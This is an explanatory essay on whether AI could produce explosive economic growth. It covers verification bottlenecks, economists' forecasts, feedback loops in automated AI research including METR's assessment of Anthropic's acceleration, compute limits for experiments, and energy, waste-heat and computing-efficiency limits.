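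Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write and one hour to check. If AI does all the writing, that person can deliver eleven times as many reports. After that, better AI won't increase output unless checking gets faster.

Catalini and colleagues think that people who can check AI's work well may even become scarcer. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer people who can become experts. Existing experts also supply the data that trains AI to replace them. Companies under pressure to compete would then be tempted to use AI without checking its work. Measured output would rise, but some of it would be faulty, and other people would bear much of the harm.

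Catalini and colleagues warn that if one AI system checks a similar one, it may miss the same errors because the two share blind spots. But some checking doesn't require judgment. Software can run a program against a set of tests, and a measuring device can reject a faulty part. Employers also rarely check everything their staff do. If inspecting one item in a hundred is enough, each inspector can cover a hundred times as much work.

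Verification is therefore most likely to hold back growth where errors are rare, expensive and slow to appear, as in designing bridges or testing drugs. Even there, an insurer with good data on past failures could cover the risk without reviewing each case. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell this kind of guarantee, but someone first has to collect the failure data.

When AI automates most of a job, the remaining tasks can keep many people employed. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend more time on what the client wants. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that their numbers and pay have since risen. Radiologists do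 more than read scans, so automating that task makes their other work more valuable.

### Laws and the preference for people

Laws can reserve a task for humans even if a machine does it better. A rule that only a licensed doctor may prescribe a drug creates a weak link, just as a technical limit would. Its effect depends on how much human time the rule requires. A doctor who only has to sign could approve hundreds of prescriptions a day, but one who has to examine every patient could approve perhaps twenty.

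Organisational and political change can also be slow, and Conversable Economist counts both among the weak links that could limit growth. Unlike a technical obstacle, a law can be repealed with a single vote, and competition between countries could force its repeal, as Binder argues about bans on robots. Legal limits are therefore more likely to delay growth than to cap it permanently, except where voters want to keep them.

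Some people may also want other people to serve, teach or entertain them. Jones suggests we may choose to value experiences that involve people, such as art, music and sport. Catalini and colleagues expect human connection to keep its value. This fits Restrepo's idea of supplementary work, which people keep doing even though growth doesn't depend on it.

A preference for human company would slow the growth of consumption if cheaper goods can't replace that company, as in Baumol's example. But machines could keep multiplying, as in Trammell and Korinek's economy, where robots build robots and only consumer goods need people. Only human tasks that are essential to producing capital, such as fitting out a chip factory or approving its construction, can limit the growth of capital.

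### What economists forecast

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, or roughly 0.7 percent over a decade. He judged that most tasks AI could affect were worth little or beyond what it could do reliably. His forecast is now mainly of historical interest because it relied on what AI could do at the time.

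Others have predicted more, according to a review of earlier work in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Aghion and Bunel, also in 2024, estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, using different assumptions about how many tasks companies could profitably automate. In 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the countries where it affects the most work. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected a much smaller effect, with output only 1.5 percent higher by 2035.

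Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues also surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, asking them to predict American growth. Participants gave one forecast based on all their beliefs and another for a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

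| Median forecast of annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Based on all beliefs | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Their overall forecast of 2.5 percent is above the 1.3 and 1.6 percent in two official long-range projections for the same years, so they expect AI to help.

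The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent growth in the rapid scenario is surprisingly low. It lies between the results of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, but is far below the one in which all machines improve like computers, even though weak links play a large role in that model. The forecast makes sense only if companies are very slow to use machines that can already do most work, or if a few human tasks remain essential. The economists were also unsure of it, with a median range of 1 to 7 percent.

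The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, gives the respondents' reasons. Many expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did, and some expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy. Some doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so.

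The economists answered before most of this year's advances in AI, and some would probably now put the chance of rapid progress higher. That alone would not make the forecasts agree. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

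## Whether AI research speeds up growth further

In the AK model, an economy that only builds more copies of the same machines grows at a steady rate. If people save 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and capital produces its own value in a year, the economy grows by 15 percent a year. Better technology raises that rate. If every machine produced twice as much, the economy would grow by 35 percent a year.

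Technology improves largely through research. If machines can do research, higher output pays for more machine researchers, and their ideas raise output again. This feedback drives the acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's simulations and is the main reason to expect growth to keep speeding up once it is fast. The main reason to doubt this is that new ideas get harder to find.

### Ideas that get harder to find

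*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with progress in several industries. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI developers have also used up some easy gains. For example, they could remove duplicate text from their training data only once, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

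Better technology also gives researchers better tools, so the net effect could go either way. Suppose technology stands at 100 and researchers add 10 points a year, an improvement of 10 percent. By the time it reaches 200, they have to add 20 points a year to keep up that pace. They will do so if every 1 percent gain in technology raises the number of points they add per year by 1 percent. If it raises that number by only 0.8 percent, they will add 17.4 points and progress will slow to 8.7 percent a year. If it raises it by 1.2 percent, they will add 23 points and progress will speed up to 11.5 percent a year.

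| Level of technology (start = 1) | Progress per year if a 1% gain adds 0.8% to discovery | If it adds 1% | If it adds 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 10% | 16% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 10% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 10% | 40% |
| Level reached after 50 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The simplest condition for acceleration is therefore that a 1 percent gain in technology raises the rate of discovery by more than 1 percent, with the numbers of human researchers and chips held fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration. It notes that in industries from farming to semiconductors, a 1 percent gain in technology has raised the rate of discovery by well under 1 percent, so steady progress has required ever more researchers.

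AI gives better technology a second way to speed up discovery. Suppose 1 percent better algorithms directly raise the rate of discovery by 0.4 percent. They also make AI systems more capable, and the extra research those systems do raises the rate by another 0.7 percent. Progress accelerates because the total, 1.1 percent, is larger than the 1 percent improvement in algorithms, although neither effect would have been enough alone.

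The acceleration can also be brief. If training an AI system involves two processes that each use half the compute, eliminating the compute needed for one halves the total. After that, the other process limits further progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind because AI will help with some parts of research much more than others.

### Adding the economy to the loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) extends the condition to several research fields where progress in one helps the others, and to an economy that funds them all.

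Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or chip design raises the rate of discovery in its own field by 0.8 percent and in the other by 0.3 percent. Each field would slow down on its own. If both improve by 1 percent, the rate of discovery in each rises by 1.1 percent, so both accelerate. With more fields and unequal effects, the equivalent of the 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects, and the fields accelerate if it is above one.

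Chips and data can enter the table as well, since output pays for them. For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues write the combined condition as a sum of three loops:

software loop + loop through training compute and data + loop through research compute > 1

A loop's strength is the percentage gain that a 1 percent gain produces after one pass through the loop. In the software loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the other two loops, more capable AI raises output, which pays for larger training runs in one and for more experiments and machine researchers in the other. If the strengths were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, they would sum to 1.1. Because that sum exceeds 1, research that would slow down on a fixed stock of chips could accelerate in an economy that keeps buying more.

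The loops run at different speeds. A company can start using a better algorithm within weeks, but a chip factory takes years to build. If acceleration depends on the two economic loops, construction time limits how fast it can happen. "Output" in this model can also mean the revenue of one AI company. That version of the loop is already happening, as better models bring in customers and investors, and the company spends their money on chips.

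### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues set the economic loops aside and estimate the software loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so the same result needs a third of the training compute. AI companies' research staff and chips for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. On this record, 1 percent more research effort yields about 1 percent better algorithms.
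2. Algorithms have to improve by about 15 percent to raise a model's score by one point.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this standard, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

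The present figure is estimated at about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. In a more recent survey, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded; 15 percent per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the figure is 4.4 percent.

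An average over a year and a half is a poor guide to the latest models, which probably add more per point than the early ones did. The threshold is even less certain, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Using tenfold in the same formula lowers the threshold to between 7 and 8 percent, which the 9 percent would already exceed. Using 1.5-fold gives a threshold of over 40 percent.

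The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than algorithms improve, the threshold is higher than 15 percent. For now, the calculation mainly shows which quantities matter. AI companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and machine researchers.

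One direct test suggests that AI agents doing research still run out of ideas quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had agents look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People contributing to the same project needed about $2,500 of labour for each further 1 percent gain in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

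### Anthropic's acceleration

In August 2026, METR staff began an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal test results, staffing and compute. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

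The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and to 1.1 under the least favourable analysis. It also covers only well-specified tasks. METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

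Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI did double the pace, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't change, the amount of work has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings her rough estimate to tenfold.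 Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Even a twelvefold gain would not clearly meet the 15 percent threshold. It would meet it only if the internal models staff use scored no more than about 17 points above the February 2025 model. Opus 4.8 already scored 16 points above that model, and the internal models are probably further ahead.

Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. In one formula he uses, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, progress roughly doubles if their compute stays the same and quadruples if their compute also quadruples. Counting this extra compute, he estimates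 that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't show how much compute went into experiments.

Both findings can be right, because research can run at twice its old pace without being self-sustaining. If the gain depends on a growing supply of chips, or if each new model helps less than the last, progress will slow when the supply does. Still, the assessment is the best evidence so far that the feedback is large. In August 2025, experts put the chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029 at 20 percent, and superforecasters put it at 8 percent. Those forecasts look cautious after a doubling at one company within about a year.

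### AI's proofs in mathematics

Some of the clearest evidence that machines can have original ideas comes from outside AI companies' own research. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to very hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In November, OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One of the solutions is a long-sought type of efficient algorithm for linear programming, a method that companies use to plan production and deliveries.

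These results are strong evidence that AI can help with more than the routine parts of research. But mathematics is an unusually favourable field, since it needs no laboratory and a program can check a finished proof. In September, Cunningham and colleagues said they expected rapid progress first in fields such as mathematics, software and games, and slower progress wherever results are hard to check.

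AI research falls between mathematics and the laboratory sciences in how much it depends on costly experiments. Researchers can tell within minutes whether a program makes chips run a model faster. But a new model design may do well in small tests and fail in a large one, so someone has to pay for the large test.

### Whether experiments limit AI research

AI experiments use a lot of chips. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research compute for the final training runs of released models, and the rest for experiments and other training. If the number of AI systems doing research multiplied but the number of chips available for experiments did not, their ideas might have to wait to be tested.

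How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers' work and compute for experiments. The table shows research output relative to its starting level if the two initially take equal shares of spending and the compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times as much researchers' work | A thousand times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
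| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using changes in the relative price of researchers and compute at leading AI companies. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, which covers every row of the table. The elasticity is hard to measure partly because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If a test on a small model is a good guide to a large one, clever researchers can get by with little compute, but if only near-full-size tests are informative, experiments need more compute with each generation of models.

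Research on past progress suggests that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. By one estimate, algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements are worthwhile only with a great deal of training compute, so a company that can't add chips might not benefit from them.

But researchers may have found improvements for large models because companies kept buying more chips and wanted to use them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, companies would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well on small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress on fixed compute could be feasible in that case. Automated researchers might also choose their experiments better, or drop the bad ones earlier. No one has been able to test any of this properly, because compute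 has never stopped growing.

### Efficiency and capability

AI systems that do research need compute to run, in addition to the compute their experiments use. Tadepalli's October model deals with the compute needed to run them. He observes that standard models treat research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

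An explosion driven by software alone requires both AI's efficiency at the tasks it can do and its capability to do new ones to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as in Baumol's cost disease. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips is spread over more tasks, so each gets less machine labour. AI never does every research task in this model, but progress can still explode if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

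Tadepalli estimates AI capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes slightly less than half of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He calculates from the spread of lengths among METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

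Each condition requires a return above one, meaning that a doubling of cumulative research improves AI more than enough to produce the next doubling at the same pace. His central estimate of the return is 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate for efficiency, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace.

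When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates. His result that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, because efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of cases. That result still depends on METR's tasks resembling AI researchers' work, and those tasks are probably tidier than most real research.

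The model assumes that experiments never run short of chips, so it doesn't settle the dispute over whether they will. If they do, progress could stall even with both returns above one.

### Fast software progress with slow physical growth

AI research could accelerate without doing much for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that most jobs require. The software loop needs only the narrow kind. An AI system could keep getting better at improving AI while remaining poor at running a warehouse, perhaps because no one had collected the right data. But a system tasked only with beating a benchmark might discover a way to learn new tasks from very few examples, which robots could then use.

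Even broad progress in software has a limited direct effect on an economy of factories. By Binder's figures for emergency operation, the growth rate of a fully automated economy would rise only from 0.79 to 0.85 if better software made machine labour free. The gain would be larger if machine labour is much more expensive than he assumes. Better software could bring full automation years earlier but do little to speed up growth afterwards.

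To raise the growth rate much further, AI would have to improve physical technology by designing machines that cost less to build or factories that produce more with the same equipment. Ideas for such improvements also get harder to find. In the earlier US estimate, doubling the level of technology makes the next 1 percent improvement eight times as hard. If the same were true in the economy from the start of this section, which grows by 15 percent a year, and AI multiplied research effort a thousandfold, technology would at first improve a thousand times as fast. Progress would fall back to its old pace once technology was ten times as good, and by then the economy would be growing by 195 percent a year.

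The result is very different if half of research spending goes on physical tests that AI can't speed up. With an elasticity of substitution of one half between tests and the rest of the work, unlimited thinking would only double the amount of research done. Progress would return to its old pace after technology had improved by 26 percent, and the economy would be growing by 20 percent a year instead of 15.

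Physical tests, such as wafer runs in chip factories, often take a long time. It is hard to check in one year whether a machine part will survive ten years of use. Simulations can replace some tests. Machines could run many others in parallel, but the economy would first have to build more laboratories and test plants.

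## Fixed inputs and the physical limits of energy

Machines that do all the work and research would still need land and energy. Investment can make both easier to obtain, for example by covering a desert with solar panels, but it can't increase the Earth's surface area or the Sun's energy output. Inputs that investment can't increase are called fixed inputs.

### How a fixed input brings diminishing returns back

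In the AK model, doubling the number of machines doubles output. If production also needs land, and the amount of land stays the same, output rises by less. Suppose land earns a tenth of all income and its elasticity of substitution with machines is one. Output is then proportional to the number of machines raised to the power 0.9, so doubling the machines raises output by 87 percent.

The table applies this to the earlier economy, which starts at 35 percent growth, saves 20 percent of output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year. Technology stays the same.

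| Machines (start = 1) | Growth in machines if fixed inputs earn 10% of income | If they earn 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 27% | 15% |
| 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 15% | almost none |

If fixed inputs earn 10 percent of income, growth stops only when the economy has about a billion times as many machines as it started with. If they earn 30 percent, growth stops at about a thousand times as many, with output at 128 times its original level.

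Better technology can keep growth going after that. The long-run growth rate of output equals total factor productivity growth divided by fixed inputs' share of income, as in the Solow model with land in place of workers. Productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year would sustain output growth of 13 percent if fixed inputs earned 10 percent of income, and 4.3 percent if they earned 30 percent.

### The 0.68 threshold

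Growing output also pays for more research, which could make technology improve faster and faster. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu work out how much fixed inputs can hold an economy back before this acceleration fails. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when every input that investment can increase rises by 1 percent. In the example with land, d is 0.9. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if

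d + r > 1

In their work on research productivity, Bloom, Jones and colleagues put r at about 0.32 for the US economy, so d has to be above 0.68.

Doubling the inputs shows where this number comes from. If d is 0.68, doubling all the machines, factories and chips raises output 1.60-fold, and doubling research effort eventually improves technology 1.25-fold. Together these double output, so output keeps pace with the inputs it pays for and growth is steady. If d is 0.9, the same two doublings raise output 2.33-fold, and growth speeds up.

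The calculation assumes that machines can do both research and production, that the economy invests a fixed share of output in each, and that better ideas raise all output proportionally. It also assumes that r, estimated from a century of human research, is the same for machines. If r were 0.2, the threshold would be 0.8.

Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee fast growth. If doubling research spending doubles the rate of discovery and d is 0.9, growth becomes ten times as fast only after output has risen about 350,000-fold. An economy growing at 3 percent a year would run into other limits long before this feedback raised its growth rate to 30 percent. So explosive growth would have to come mainly from cheap machine labour, with research adding to it.

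The acceleration can also end early, because d can fall as output grows. Suppose fixed inputs such as land start with a tenth of income, and the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is one half. As machines multiply, fixed inputs become scarcer relative to machines and take a growing share of income. Once output has risen 3.2-fold, their share has reached 32 percent, d has fallen to 0.68, and growth stops accelerating. Without better technology, output can never exceed ten times its starting level.

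Erdil and Besiroglu accept that growth might accelerate only briefly and stop short of 30 percent a year, but they find that land leaves a lot of room for expansion. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could grow to more than 60 times their current area. They argue that a hundredfold rise in output would still count as explosive if it took 20 years or less. That is slightly generous, since a hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26 percent a year. To average 30 percent, the rise would have to take less than 18 years.

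They also estimate the odds from history. Growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since early farming, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. By a simple statistical rule, that gives a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth accelerates another tenfold. A single past case is very weak evidence, and they settle on a lower chance, between 10 and 33 percent, that fixed inputs prevent explosive growth.

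### Energy as an input

The world used a little over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new energy in 2025*. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports an IEA figure of 655 exajoules. These totals correspond to average power use of 19 to 21 terawatts. At an average price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the lower total would cost about $8 trillion, or roughly 7 percent of world output.

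Energy matters more than its small share of costs suggests, because little can replace it at short notice. A household with a gas boiler will burn nearly as much gas after a price rise as before. Estimates vary, but typical ones imply that a 10 percent rise in energy prices reduces use by about 2 percent within a year and about 6 percent in the long run, once people have replaced boilers, cars and factory equipment. This year, war in the Middle East has made electricity more expensive to generate in many regions. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) still forecasts that global consumption will rise by 3.6 percent, faster than last year. That fits a weak short-run response, although many customers pay fixed tariffs and haven't yet faced the increase.

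Because energy is a small part of total costs, these figures are close to the elasticity of substitution between energy and all other inputs. The formula for infinitely productive tasks gives how much output could rise if energy stayed fixed and all other inputs became unlimited. Output would not quite double with an elasticity of 0.2, but could rise 54-fold with an elasticity of 0.6. An energy shortage could therefore stop a boom within a few years but would matter much less over decades.

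Very fast growth would shorten that wait. If the capital stock grew by 30 percent a year, equipment more than five years old would make up at most about a quarter of it, so most machines could be designed for expensive energy. The long-run estimate is still uncertain because it is based on price changes far smaller than a fixed energy supply would cause in an economy 50 times as large.

Economies also become more energy-efficient over time. The energy needed per unit of world output fell by about 1.8 percent in 2025, after falling 1 percent the year before, according to the IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025). At the 2025 rate, it would halve in 38 years. Output has grown faster than energy use, but total energy demand still rose by 1.3 percent, as the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports.

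Factories may be the hardest part of the economy to make more energy-efficient. Industry accounted for about two thirds of the growth in final energy demand since 2019, and its progress on energy efficiency has slowed sharply, according to the IEA's *Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025*. An economy of robots building factories would be mostly industry.

### Sunlight and waste heat

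About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, roughly 8,600 times the 20 terawatts people use. Energy use could therefore double 13 times before it matched all the sunlight. Erdil and Besiroglu use a lower figure for sunlight and a higher one for energy use, which leaves room for a thousandfold increase, or 10 doublings.

Waste heat could become a problem much sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it. After about six doublings, human energy use would equal 1 percent of that absorbed sunlight, or 1,200 terawatts, which is 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, and the usual estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by 3°C. By the same estimate, waste heat on this scale would eventually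 warm it by a little under 2°C.

The table converts both limits into years. Efficiency gains reduce the energy needed per unit of output by 1.8 percent a year, as they did in 2025.

| Output growth per year | Years until waste heat is 1% of absorbed sunlight, no efficiency gains | With gains | Years until energy use equals all sunlight, no efficiency gains | With gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 207 | 2,500 | 458 | 5,500 |
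| 10% | 43 | 53 | 95 | 118 |
| 30% | 16 | 17 | 35 | 37 |
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 |

Energy efficiency largely determines how fast energy use rises when the economy grows 2 percent a year, but it has little effect when growth is 30 percent. At that rate, even the 4 percent annual efficiency gains that nearly 200 governments set as a goal in 2023 would add less than two years to the 17 years.

Efficiency gains in heavy industry will also run out. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry requires, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Output could still shift towards things that need little energy, such as software or better designs. If a typical product became a hundred times as valuable to people without using more energy, an economy growing by 30 percent a year could continue at that rate for another 17 or 18 years.

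The waste-heat limit applies mainly to fossil fuels, nuclear power and any energy beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels on pale sand absorb more than the sand would. This is a strong reason to run a very large economy on Earth on solar power, which needs land.

### Land and materials for solar power

A solar panel that converts 25 percent of sunlight into electricity delivers about 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site, averaged over day and night and after losses from dust and heat. Such panels would have to cover 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain, to supply the world's present energy use of 20 terawatts. Supplying 1,200 terawatts would take 30 million square kilometres, about the area of Africa. Covering all land would yield 6,000 terawatts, 300 times present energy use.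 If output grew 30 percent a year without gains in energy efficiency, energy demand would reach that level in 22 years.

People would object long before then, because the same land grows food and holds forests. Many communities already vote against single data centres. The practical limit on solar power probably depends more on how much land people will give up than on how much there is.

Building the panels quickly is a separate problem. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), solar power supply grew by around 30 percent in 2025, while total energy supply grew by 1.7 percent. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could expand its electricity supply.

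He starts with payback time, the time an industry needs to produce enough to replace its own capital. Machine-tool factories take about a month. In an all-electric economy that runs on today's large solar farms, power generation takes 1.6 years, far longer than any other industry, so relying on such farms would slow growth.

Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to help them survive outdoors for decades. A fast-growing economy wouldn't need equipment to last that long, so Binder designs a panel to last one year. It is a thin plastic film with two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very well, and robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. Iron batteries, which rust as they discharge and turn the rust back into iron as they charge, would store power for the night.

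With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, this system would take about 10 days to generate the energy needed to make it. If that were the only limit, the power supply could grow at a continuous rate of 35 a year. Building the smelters and factories lowers the rate to 20, and construction delays lower it to 16, at which the power supply doubles every 16 days. Across four versions of the design, the doubling time stays between about 10 days and a month, even with delays of up to 12 days at each step in the supply chain.

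These are upper limits because they count only energy. Robots and chips have long supply chains that might take much longer to expand. The design also depends on parts that don't yet work at scale. The catalyst in the batteries, for example, has run for only hundreds of hours and would have to last a year.

Some materials would run short before land does. The panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, although seawater contains more iodine and a different type of panel might need no caesium. By Binder's figures, the system would need more than all identified copper resources at about 1,700 terawatts, with panels on less than a third of the land. This conflicts with his claim that copper would become a limit only after panels covered most land. Aluminium could replace some of the copper.

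If the supply of solar panels doubled every month, they would cover all land in a little over eight months. If these estimates are roughly right, the time it takes to make panels wouldn't limit solar power in the long run.

### How much computing a joule can do

Computing has much more room for efficiency gains than steelmaking. The ultimate limit for ordinary computers comes from the loss of information. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits on a chip, takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, three different inputs could have produced it, and the chip keeps no record of which one did. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release heat of at least

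k × T × ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Chips today use about a million times the Landauer energy each time they switch, according to *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026). But ordinary chips can't close the whole gap. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains that a transistor needs at least ten times the Landauer energy to keep random heat from flipping its bits. Even a simple 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and the chip also has to charge the wires between them. The paper samples from a range of values for each quantity, and its central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, give or take a factor of five.

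If chips performed 35 percent more operations per joule each year, they would use up that improvement about 18 years after the H100's launch, around 2040. After that, computation could grow only as fast as its energy supply, unless designers found a different way to build chips. Forecasts of this kind have been too early before. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calculated that, on pessimistic assumptions, chips could reach the Landauer limit in less than 18 years if efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years. Graphics chips have since taken about 2.7 years to double their efficiency.

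A 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would still make machine thinking a minor use of energy. If matching a brain takes 10^15 operations per second, an H100 needs about 700 watts to do it, and a chip at the estimated limit would need about 3.5. World energy use is about 2,500 watts per person, most of it for heating, transport and making things. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that physics would allow computers on Earth to run 10^17 virtual workers, over ten million times today's population. If each of them also used as much energy as a person does now, their number could reach only a thousand to ten thousand times today's population. Energy would therefore limit the physical economy well before it limited machine thinking.

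### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to computers that erase information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards. It computes an answer, copies it, then undoes the intermediate steps, which returns the memory they used to its blank state without erasing information.

A reversible chip also has to move electric charge slowly. An ordinary chip charges a wire at full voltage and then drains it, which turns all that energy into heat. A reversible chip raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns most of the charge to the power supply. Taking twice as long over each step halves the energy lost. Thornton points out that when a reversible chip does erase a bit, it loses the full switching energy, about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversible design could therefore save energy long before chips get near that limit.

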